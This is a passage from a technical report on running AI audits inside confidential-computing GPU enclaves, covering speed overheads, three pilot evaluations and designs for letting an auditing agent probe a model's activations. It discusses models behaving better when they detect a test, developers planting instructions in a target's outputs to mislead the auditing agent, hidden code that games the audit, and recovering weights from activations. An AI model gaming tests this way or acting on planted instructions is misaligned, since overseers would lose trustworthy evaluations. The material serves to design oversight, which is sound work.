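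*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that confidential mode reduced speed by less than 9% on average, and by almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100. The second result could lead readers to underestimate the slowdown on faster setups, because that model produced only 2.5 tokens per second in either mode. At 400 milliseconds per token, even 10 extra milliseconds would barely show.

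The smallest differences in these studies may be noise. Khan and colleagues measured one setting several times and got losses of 1.1%, 2.8%, 3.6% and 4.8%. An early test gave a 16% loss on a task where the true figure was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Most of the other Blackwell figures come from single runs. None of the Blackwell studies in the table is independent of the industry, so an overseer should measure the speed again on the audit machine.

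### How an auditor's workload changes the loss

If a step normally takes time $T$ and confidential mode adds a fixed delay $C$, the time per step rises by $C/T$. Handling more requests together makes $T$ longer without adding much to $C$, so the percentage increase shrinks. For example, with Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, the time per token rose by 118% with one request, 99% with four, 69% with 16 and 49% with 32. The last two tests also used longer prompts, which shrink the increase for the same reason.

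An auditing agent that reads each answer before choosing its next question would come close to the worst-case slowdown. It could reduce the slowdown by pursuing dozens of lines of questioning at once. If it spends days on one long conversation, the developer and the overseer should allow twice the usual time, unless they have tuned the software.

With tuned software, Khan and colleagues found no measurable slowdown on eight B200s with one to eight requests, and a slowdown of about 5% with 64 or more. Their software had removed most of the fixed delay, leaving the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which grows with the number of requests.

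The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. With 32 requests at once, the same tuned system lost 14% of its speed when answers were 256 tokens long and about 1% when they were 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and much less while writing each token, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. An audit of thousands of yes-or-no questions would therefore slow down more than one that asks for long explanations.

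Many services use speculative decoding, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This requires more communication between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the confidential-mode delay on one Blackwell GPU from about 21–26% to 70%, so an audit team should test whether the technique still saves time.

Long conversations cause another delay if the GPU runs out of memory and the software moves their stored keys and values to the CPU's memory. An agent that keeps returning to an earlier point to try a different question would need this data repeatedly. In Yin and Wang's test on a B300, fetching it back raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap feature reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

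### Splitting a model across four or eight GPUs

A frontier model has to run on several GPUs, which exchange results at every layer. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell. In a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer, that would add two to three milliseconds per token.

Verma and Drean attribute the delay to NVIDIA's secret firmware and expect it to be hard to remove with other software. Encrypting the links doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Hopper leaves them unencrypted and still had a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper.

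Khan and colleagues' results suggest that software can avoid much of this delay. Their tuned system produced a token every 5.8 milliseconds when serving one request on eight GPUs. Adding 10 microseconds to each of a hundred exchanges per token would have made it about 17% slower, but they found no slowdown. Perhaps the delay applies only to exchanges that need a separate command, and their software avoids it by carrying out exchanges inside an operation that is already running. A test that changed only the exchange method could show whether this is the reason.

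Using fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown when the model fits on them. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 with vLLM on four B300s and on eight. With one request, confidential mode kept 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. Khan and colleagues' tuned system lost half as much throughput on four B200s as on eight, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight.

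Dividing the work differently across GPUs can also reduce the speed loss. When every GPU works on part of the same attention calculation, longer prompts mean more encrypted traffic. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, the speed loss on MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5, they gave each GPU its own requests for the attention calculation and spread only the experts across GPUs. The loss then fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew. With this arrangement, each GPU needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the attention weights.

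On Blackwell, confidential mode also stops the NVSwitch chips from adding up the GPUs' results as they pass through, which normally saves work and traffic. The switches can't add encrypted data, so the GPUs have to send their results to one another and do the sums themselves. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode keeps this feature because its switches handle unencrypted data. Auditors using Blackwell therefore lose some speed but don't have to trust the switches.

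Programs that depend on the shortcut can lose a lot of speed. According to gentic.news, a cloud operator reported a 61% slowdown with SGLang and blamed the missing shortcut. The report gives few details, but the model was Qwen3.5-397B, the same one on which NVIDIA measured a loss of 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA's patches include a version of one important operation that works without the shortcut. NVIDIA also ran its normal-mode test without an SGLang option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs, which may have made the difference between the modes look smaller.

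### Training

Training on several confidential GPUs is much faster on real hardware than in early research, which suggested it would be impractical. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger batches of gradients cut the GPT-2 figure to about three. But NVIDIA had not released a suitable driver, so the researchers imitated its encryption with their own programs on the GPUs.

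Verma and Drean trained models on real eight-GPU machines:

| Model and GPUs | Throughput lost, training all weights | Throughput lost, training an add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), H200s | 18% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), B300s | 21% | 30% |

The add-on method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of new ones. Each step takes less computing, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. An overseer training the target model to reveal a suppressed skill would probably use this method, because ordinary training needs far more memory. A 30% loss of speed would turn a seven-hour run into a ten-hour one.

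Khan and colleagues found smaller slowdowns on eight B200s with different training software. Confidential mode made training steps take 11% to 13% longer with two-byte numbers. When they used one-byte numbers for part of the work, steps took 24% longer, because there was less arithmetic but just as much encrypted traffic.

### Loading the weights

Yin and Wang cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GB model, from 287 seconds to 8.4. Both times are for confidential mode, so the 287 seconds doesn't show how much that mode slows loading. The weights should have taken about six seconds to load at the 11 GB per second Yin and Wang measured for ordinary copying. The default loader was slow mainly because it handled the files inefficiently.

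Reading the files with eight threads reduced the time to 57 seconds, and a faster loading program reduced it to 36. Opening several encrypted copying channels at once then reduced it to 20 seconds. The final version prepared the channels before loading began and closed them in the background afterwards, which reduced the time to 8.4 seconds.

Programmers are often advised to lock data in place in the CPU's memory so that the GPU can fetch it directly, but in confidential mode this can be slower than ordinary copying. Verma and Drean found that the speed of this method fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary copying fell from 19.2 to 15.

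At 11 GB per second, a hypothetical two-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about three minutes to copy through one channel. If eight GPUs each loaded their own share at that rate, the copy would take about 23 seconds. Reading the file from disk, decrypting it and checking its hash would probably take longer. Attestation adds little time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for a processor and one H200, with the checking service on the same machine.

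Loading time matters more if the audit keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that switched repeatedly between three models. The GPU handled 45% to 70% more requests per unit of time in normal mode than in confidential mode, although loaded models ran equally fast in both. The auditing agent and the target model should therefore each stay loaded on their own GPUs. An overseer comparing many versions of a model should finish testing each version before loading the next.

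### What software can fix and what needs new hardware

Software changes can remove most of the slowdown in launches and small copies. The main ones are to record operations in CUDA graphs, move the waiting to a separate thread and stop locking data in memory. Some programs time several versions of an operation and choose the fastest. They need a different clock in confidential mode because NVIDIA disables the usual one to prevent information from leaking through timing.

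In an audit, anyone making these changes has to finish before the two sides agree on the software's hash. A developer may have its own secret serving program, which NVIDIA's public patches don't cover. Its engineers would have to adapt the program themselves or accept a speed loss closer to the 11% to 39% that standard software showed on a single Blackwell GPU.

Encrypting the links between GPUs will still slow down communication on Blackwell. Khan and colleagues measured an 11% to 18% drop in the speed of direct copies between GPUs. Software can reduce the number of exchanges but can't make the encrypted links faster. Bringing back arithmetic in the switches would require either trusting the switches with unencrypted data or designing new ones that both sides could verify.

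The bounce buffer needs a hardware replacement. The planned replacement is TDISP, the standard for direct access, but in October 2026 *CVM-Store* (2026) described it as not yet widely available commercially.

TDISP could help most when a model is spread over several servers. Khan and colleagues point out that if the GPU and the network card both supported it, they could exchange data directly inside the enclave instead of going through the processor at both ends. Until both do, the time estimate for auditing a model too large for one server has to include this extra step, which none of these studies has timed.

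## Tests already run inside enclaves

Researchers published three main trials of enclave audits between 2024 and 2026. Only the last used a secret model and secret questions, and its evaluator still had to trust some of the developer's code.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on other people's private data, rehearsed an AI evaluation in an H100 enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of an H100 enclave for AI evaluation across two organizations.

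The test used a public model and public data, so neither side risked any secrets. GPT-2, released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's private questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and one H100 GPU.

A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and the data, then submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real ones. Both organizations read and approved the code. The enclave received the real files, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

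With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The total excludes the time each organization needed to get internal permission. The team had planned to measure that time but published no figure.

The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to most frontier developers. Participants also found the technical detail difficult and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

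### An audit with a public record

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, looked at how members of the public could know that the model answering them had been through an audit. Their design has three stages:

1. The developer can compress its model inside an enclave, which publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
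2. A second enclave runs the auditor's code and questions against the model and outputs a single overall result. A signed statement in a public log ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
3. Users send their prompts to an enclave that has checked its model against the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that identifies the audited model and its result.

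Releasing only a single score makes it hard for anyone to smuggle out model weights or test questions, but it also prevents the auditor from explaining what they found.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect programs on a processor but had no GPU. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, compressed to half a byte per parameter. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation. They repeated the test on ordinary processors and on a GPU:

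| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, one L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 2.2 times as much as inference on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as inference on a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second seems to be a mistake, because the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 is between the cost on an ordinary processor ($2.61) and the cost on a GPU ($0.12).

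Encryption caused little of this extra cost. On four cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary program. It cost twice as much because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave some of its cores to the host. The rest of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. The researchers expected that GPU enclaves could cut the overhead to about a factor of five, and the overhead later measured on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs has been much lower than that.

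The GPU ran the model at full precision and allowed longer inputs, which probably explains its higher accuracy. The compressed model scored seven points lower, which is a problem for the first stage of the design. A signed statement can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but an audit of the compressed model might still miss things that the original can do.

The prototype used public models and public questions, and the researchers didn't have to negotiate with an outside developer. They suggest running the same audit on several makes of enclave, so that skeptics can rely on the signature of the company they trust most. This would make the result more credible, but it would also put the weights and questions at greater risk, since an attacker would only have to break one of the enclaves to get them.

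### The double-blind test of Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the trial double-blind because the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights and the developer doesn't see the evaluator's prompts.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google DeepMind supplied. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, evaluated the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google Cloud supplied the machine, which had an Intel TDX processor and one H100, and OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange.

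AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI used them to test whether the model would help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

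Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", which is generous. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes models of "Flash size and below" as the smaller ones in the series, trained partly to imitate larger models. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates the preview version to June 2025, more than a year before the announcement. By March 2026 the model had a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which appears in Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026). A leak of this model would have hurt Google much less than a leak of its best one.

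The choice of machine also reveals roughly how large the model can be. If all the weights were in the H100's 80 GB of memory, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or fewer than 40 billion at two bytes each.

### How each side approves code it cannot fully read

Because both sides' code may contain trade secrets, Trask and colleagues propose a procedure that lets each side hide parts of its code from the other:

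1. One side launches the enclave and pays for it. Apart from the off switch, this gives it no special powers.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it independently.
3. Either side can upload a mock, a fake model or benchmark that accepts the same commands as the real one. The other side uses it to write and try out code.
4. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with the secret passages redacted.
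5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side, or both, they agreed on. It then shuts down.

Approving a redacted program would be reckless without some limit on what the hidden passages can do. Trask and colleagues based their limit on the fact that even a secret program consists mostly of ordinary operations. A language model adds and multiplies tables of numbers, usually with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The developer's secret is how it combines these functions.

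Inside the enclave, OpenMined's tool syft-restrict can check that a hidden passage of code calls only functions on an agreed allowlist. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, but not starting a network server. The evaluator never reads the passage but learns that the code cannot send the prompts out over the network.

This protects the developer's weights less well. The evaluator's hidden code could steal them without a network connection by copying them into the result, which the evaluator receives. Trask and colleagues say the evaluator's allowlist must also leave out functions that could leak the developer's secrets. But a function that reads activations might be safe in a test that returns one yes-or-no answer and unsafe in one that returns a million numbers, so the two sides would also have to limit the size and form of the result.

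An allowlist doesn't prevent cheating either. A developer's hidden code could use only permitted arithmetic and still make the model refuse dangerous requests that the public version would answer. Trask and colleagues don't describe comparing the model in the enclave with the one Google's customers use.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

In the pilot, the allowlist didn't cover all the code that ran Gemini. Google's software uses both public and proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing the proprietary ones would take too much engineering. Some code inside the enclave therefore couldn't be inspected and wasn't limited by the allowlist. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the Singapore institute did too.

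The operating system inside the enclave was another compromise. Trask and colleagues' design requires reproducible builds for all the software above the chip maker's firmware. Google publishes the system's source code and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it exactly.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the host operator, the supplier of the operating system and the verifier. It might therefore have been able to read the prompts without colluding with a chip maker. It could in principle have built an operating system that copied the prompts, then published a matching hash and verified the report itself.

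Isaac and colleagues go too far when they write that Google "cannot see" the evaluator's prompts. The prompts stayed out of Google's ordinary logs, and Google could have got them only by deliberate tampering, which there is no sign that it did. This is better than sending prompts through an API because it guards against accidental leaks into training data, but it would not be enough for an overseer that suspected the developer of cheating.

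Some of these weaknesses look fixable. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute operated the host. A future test of Gemini could use another company's cloud and an independent verifier. The uninspected code is harder to fix, because Google would have to rewrite it or show it to a reviewer whom both sides trust.

The pilot also didn't test a strict egress gate. In Trask and colleagues' diagram of the design, only overall metrics leave the enclave. In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff evaluated them, so the full answers seem to have left the enclave. This was harmless in a test that used only prompts, since any customer gets the same kind of text. A report on the model's activations would need much tighter control.

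Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report by Trask and colleagues for the findings, but that report contains no scores and omits how many prompts the evaluators used and how long the tests took. Trask and colleagues took their figure for the loss of speed, less than 5%, from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. They also give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot shows that a large developer, a nonprofit and a government institute could agree on such a test and finish it, but it gives outsiders no information about how safe Gemini is.

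### Whether people are now the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles to double-blind evaluation are now legal agreements, code review and the coordination these require, rather than computing overhead.

For a fixed list of prompts, the slowdown from confidential mode almost certainly matters little if the legal work takes weeks. Suppose an evaluator runs 12,000 prompts and the answers average 500 tokens, or six million tokens in total. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured on one B300 with vLLM's default settings, generating them would take about 22 minutes in normal mode and 28 in confidential mode.

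The pilots provide weaker support for the claim. Discussions took 96% of the time in the 2024 pilot, but the test only ran GPT-2 on five rows of data, which takes less time than almost any meeting. The 2026 team published no record of the hours it spent on contracts, code review or engineering. The biggest compromise in that pilot, the uninspected Gemini code, came from an engineering problem that more meetings wouldn't have solved.

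Hardware could also become the bottleneck again in larger or deeper audits. Trask and colleagues name clusters of confidential GPUs as their next step. McCann-Sayles and Verma tested tools that read a model's activations on the much larger GLM-5.1, and report that confidential mode made this work take about a third longer.

### Work since the Gemini pilot

No later double-blind test of a proprietary frontier model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026) but doesn't appear to have published any results from it. TikTok has released an open-source tool for running an agreed test on a secret model in an enclave. Sun and Choi explain how it works in *ManaTEE* but don't report a test with an outside party.

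*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that since August, medical researchers have been able to test medical AI models on patient records in Google's enclaves without exposing the records or the models' code.

### From fixed prompts to an agent

All three trials used small models and questions people had chosen beforehand. None used an agent that read an answer and decided what to ask next, and none examined the model's activations.

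It would be impractical for both sides to approve every piece of code an agent writes. If the agent wrote 200 short scripts and each needed a 28-minute call like the one in 2024, the two sides would spend 93 hours in meetings. They would instead have to approve the agent's tools and limits once, before the audit starts. The enclave could check each new script against the allowlist of functions without further approval from either side.

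Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain highly capable models during tests. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Ordinary attestation covers only the software at launch, so this would require a program that keeps checking the weights and sandbox during the audit and is protected from the model.

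## Letting an agent investigate the model from inside

An auditing agent can't submit its tests for approval in advance, because it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. Suppose it is checking whether the target model behaves better when it can tell a test from real work. The investigation might go like this:

1. The agent writes 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing, but one looks like a test and the other like ordinary work.
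2. It records the target's activations at one layer and averages them for each kind of prompt. The difference between the averages, $v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{work}}$, roughly represents "this is a test".
3. It gives the target some tempting tasks while subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the activations at that layer, so that $h$ becomes $h - \alpha v$.
4. If the target misbehaves more often, the agent tries other layers, other values of $\alpha$ and some random vectors, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect.

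Researchers call step 3 "steering". Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it to counter models' awareness of tests, and cites its use on Mythos Preview.

Every step needs new code, but the target model receives only a few kinds of request, which are to run a prompt, copy activations or add a vector. The averaging and comparing are arithmetic that the agent can do itself. The two sides can therefore agree on which requests the target's software will accept and let the agent run any code on its own side. MIRI describes a similar approach to AI governance, in which every run of a model must pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log.

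### Pour Demain's menu of measurements

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an interface of this kind. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators have to look inside models to uncover latent risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture for doing this with two checkpoints: an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" between the evaluator's code and the model, and an egress gate between the enclave and the outside world.

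McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company hosted Pour Demain's experiments, list four measurements that the interface would offer:

| Measurement | What the interface does | What an agent could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copies the activations at chosen layers | Running a probe for deception |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations as the model runs | Testing whether a concept changes behavior |
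| Expert routing | Records which experts process each token | Checking whether dangerous requests take an unusual path |
| Input gradients | Computes how the output would shift if the input changed slightly | Finding the words in a prompt that drove an answer |

None of these requests returns the weights directly, but an agent could still work some of them out. In the last step of a typical language model, the software multiplies the final activations $h$ by a table of weights $W$ to get a score for every possible next token:

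$$s = Wh$$

If $h$ has 8,192 numbers, 8,192 independent examples of $h$ and $s$ are enough to solve for $W$. The agent could collect them in one long conversation. Token probabilities would serve almost as well as scores, because they determine the scores up to a constant. Rounding would make the result less accurate, and the rest of the model would be much harder to reconstruct. Still, the developer shouldn't rely on the menu alone to protect its weights. The egress gate also has to stop the agent from sending out what it has collected.

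The menu also leaves out training, which Charnock and colleagues include in white-box access. Training can bring out a skill that the developer has suppressed. Pour Demain's interface would need a fifth item to allow training, and the enclave would have to delete the retrained weights at the end.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the confidential hardware "production-ready" but says developers still have to build and test the measurement interface. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has since demonstrated the access controls in one of Tinfoil's enclaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the same gap across the field between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

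### Agreed plans and open-ended agents

*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype with much stricter rules. An open-weight language model runs in an enclave and carries out a plan that both parties have signed, which consists of a series of prompts and short Python programs. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The enclave counts them and releases the totals.

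The output filter can be ordinary code, so the parties can limit each run's output to a single bit, such as yes or no. That limit holds even if the language model misbehaves. But both parties read every step before signing, so the developer would see the overseer's tests, and the model can't follow up a surprising answer with a question outside the plan. The prototype also isn't secure yet, because its demo lets anyone sign in as both parties.

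An audit could use an open-ended agent to search and a fixed plan to confirm what it finds. When the agent had a possible finding, it would write a short test with a yes-or-no result. The enclave would run that test on fresh prompts and release only the result. If the developer disputed it, the overseer could reveal that test and keep the rest secret. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process that would fit here. The accused party submits new evidence or a second question, and the enclave evaluates it without releasing the underlying data.

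The agent also has to read what the target model writes, so a developer could train the target to write instructions that mislead the agent. *Auditor in a box* points out that anyone can practice this attack on a private copy of an open-weight model until it works. It suggests approving several models as agents and letting the enclave choose one at random, so that an attack has to fool all of them. An overseer that keeps its agent secret would need this less, because the developer would have no copy to practice on.

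### Tools that exist now

The software that Pour Demain tested, vLLM-Lens, supports about half of these operations. The UK AI Security Institute released it as an add-on for the serving program vLLM. It works only with the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the post that introduced the tool, this restriction makes it less flexible than some alternatives but fast enough for models with a trillion parameters. It can capture and steer activations, but it doesn't record expert routing or compute input gradients. Gradients would probably need a separate program, because they require a backward pass through the model and serving software normally runs only the forward pass.

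An agent using vLLM-Lens would send an ordinary request that also names the layers to record, or supplies a vector and the layers and tokens to apply it to. vLLM processes many requests together, so vLLM-Lens works out which activations belong to which request. One agent can therefore steer the model in one conversation, run a probe in another and ask plain questions in a third, all in the same batch.

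These requests can do more than the menu requires. In an example on Alan Cooney's software page for *vLLM-lens*, a single request steers the model and makes vLLM load a trained add-on from a file. The add-on turns the model into an "activation oracle", which gives written answers to questions about activations. That could be very useful in an audit, but it also changes the model under test. The interface should reject any field that the two sides haven't approved. Otherwise, an agent could go well beyond the menu without exploiting any bugs.

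*vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents another add-on, which takes its list of internal states from a configuration file. Before the audit begins, the two sides could fix which layers the agent may read by putting the file's hash in the attested manifest. This is easier to check than a filter on every request, but the agent couldn't switch to a new layer halfway through. A sensible compromise would be to list the permitted layers in the file and use a filter to let the agent choose among them.

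### What the GLM-5.1 test measured

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s with vLLM-Lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added 33% to 38% to the running time. That range seems to combine two models. Their post gives times in seconds for three setups, with separate percentages for GLM-5.1 in brackets. The percentages calculated from those times don't match the ones for GLM-5.1, so the times must be for another model, which the post doesn't name.

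| Setup | Other model, normal mode | Other model, confidential mode | Increase, other model | Increase, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not published |
| vLLM-Lens (also eager) | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The result for GLM-5.1 is therefore 33.4%, and the 38% comes from the other model.

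vLLM-Lens forces eager mode because it copies activations with small pieces of Python code that run at each layer, and vLLM skips that code when it replays a CUDA graph. Every operation then needs its own launch, which confidential mode slows down.

The middle row shows that eager mode accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in the other model. In eager mode without vLLM-Lens, confidential mode added 33.1%, and attaching the tool raised this by only about five percentage points. The same is probably true of GLM-5.1, but nobody has published the eager-mode figure that would confirm it.

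Turning off CUDA graphs causes a far larger slowdown than confidential mode does. In normal mode, the other model took 3.6 times as long after switching to eager mode (1.589 seconds, up from 0.445). With graphs on, confidential mode took only 1.1 times as long as normal mode. An overseer who wants both activations and confidentiality would wait 2.168 seconds instead of 0.445, nearly five times as long, and about two-thirds of the extra time would remain on an unprotected machine.

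A fivefold slowdown may be close to the worst case. In a test without confidential mode, the *vLLM-Lens* post found the tool about 20% slower than plain vLLM when generating 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model and recording one layer. With that many requests in a batch, the GPU has enough work to hide much of the delay between operations. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say how many requests they ran at once, but a small number would explain the difference.

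Confidential mode could cause a larger slowdown on newer GPUs. Verma and Drean found that it doubled the time to launch an operation on Hopper, the H200's generation, and multiplied it by 3.5 on Blackwell. Phala reports that the same vLLM setup lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. Auditors should repeat the GLM-5.1 test on Blackwell before planning a long audit there.

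The most prominent figure for this model is also the most favorable. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the page for a November event in Brussels, reports 5–7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model. That matches the 6.7% for ordinary serving with CUDA graphs and is a fair estimate for an audit that only sends prompts, but auditors who read activations with vLLM-Lens should plan for a third more inference time. OpenMined and Pour Demain, which organized the event, also planned to present a proposal for a European pilot.

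Software changes could recover much of the lost time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers under study in eager mode and leaving the others on graphs. If a twentieth of the layers needed eager mode and the delay shrank in proportion, the other model's time would fall from 2.17 seconds to about 0.58. Programmers could also record the copying as part of the graph if they knew in advance which layers to copy. Nobody appears to have published a test of either fix in an enclave.

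The GLM-5.1 test measured the tool's speed on a public model. It doesn't show how well an auditing agent would do with the tool, or whether the interface would stop an agent that tried to get around it.

### How much data the agent would move

Suppose the agent records every layer of a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number, over a conversation of 10,000 tokens:

$$10{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 13.1\ \text{GB}$$

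vLLM-Lens moves activations from the GPU to the processor's memory and compresses them there, so the full 13 GB would probably have to cross the encrypted link. It copies them from only one GPU in each group that shares a layer, because the others hold identical copies. This avoids sending the same data eight times, but it also means that a single GPU's connection carries everything.

Activations travel from the GPU to the processor, but Verma and Drean measured copying in the other direction. If the speeds are similar, the copy would take 0.9 seconds by the ordinary method (15 GB per second) and between 1.2 and 3.3 seconds with locked memory. The model would take 200 seconds to write 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, so the volume of data is a minor problem.

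The number of copies could matter more. If the software copied each layer separately for every new token, it would make 800,000 copies of 16 KB each. Yin and Wang found that even a 32-byte copy takes about 40 microseconds in confidential mode, so the fixed delays alone would add up to 32 seconds. Collecting all 80 layers on the GPU and copying them together once per token would cut those delays to 0.4 seconds, not counting the time to move the data.

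Better still, the interface could run the agent's probes on the target's own GPUs. A simple probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds up the results, which reduces 8,192 numbers to one. With one probe per layer, the 13 GB would shrink to 1.6 MB. The agent would also hold far less information about the target model, which helps the developer. But the overseer would lose some secrecy, because the probe's weights have to enter the part of the enclave where the developer's software runs.

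### Where to put the agent

The agent and the target model can share an enclave or run in two enclaves joined by an encrypted link, or the target can run in an enclave with the agent outside. The table shows what an attacker would get by exploiting a fault on either side.

| Layout | Fault on the agent's side exposes | Fault on the target's side exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | The target's weights and serving code | The agent's weights and notes, and all of the overseer's tests |
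| Two enclaves | Measurements the agent has already received | Requests the agent has already sent |
| Agent outside | The same measurements, now on a machine outside the enclave | Requests the agent has already sent |

With one enclave, the agent can read activations quickly, and the two sides need to attest only one virtual machine. A single enclave is also the only choice on a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode. But only the operating system separates the two models. If one of the agent's scripts exploited a bug to gain administrator rights, it could read the weights from memory. The developer's serving code could use a similar bug to read the agent's plans.

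Containers are the usual way to separate programs on a shared machine, but a launch measurement may not show which containers are running. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) reports that containers make enclaves easier to use but complicate the software inside them, and it finds gaps in how vendors validate their isolation claims. A small monitor program beneath the operating system could control which memory each side can reach. Both sides would have to review the monitor, but it could be much shorter than an operating system.

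Using two enclaves gives the developer a second barrier. An agent that took over its own virtual machine would still have to break through the interface program to reach the weights, and that program can be short enough for both sides to read in full. The separation also protects the overseer, because the developer's code can't read the agent's memory. But that code still receives every prompt and steering vector the agent sends, because it has to run them, so the overseer has to make sure it can't send anything out.

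With a second enclave, the agent needs its own partition of GPUs or its own server, and each enclave must check the other's attestation report before they exchange keys. A full recording of activations would also have to cross from one virtual machine to the other, and possibly onto the agent's GPUs. At similar speeds, each extra crossing would add about a second per 10,000 tokens. This overhead seems modest when the target model's weights are worth billions of dollars.

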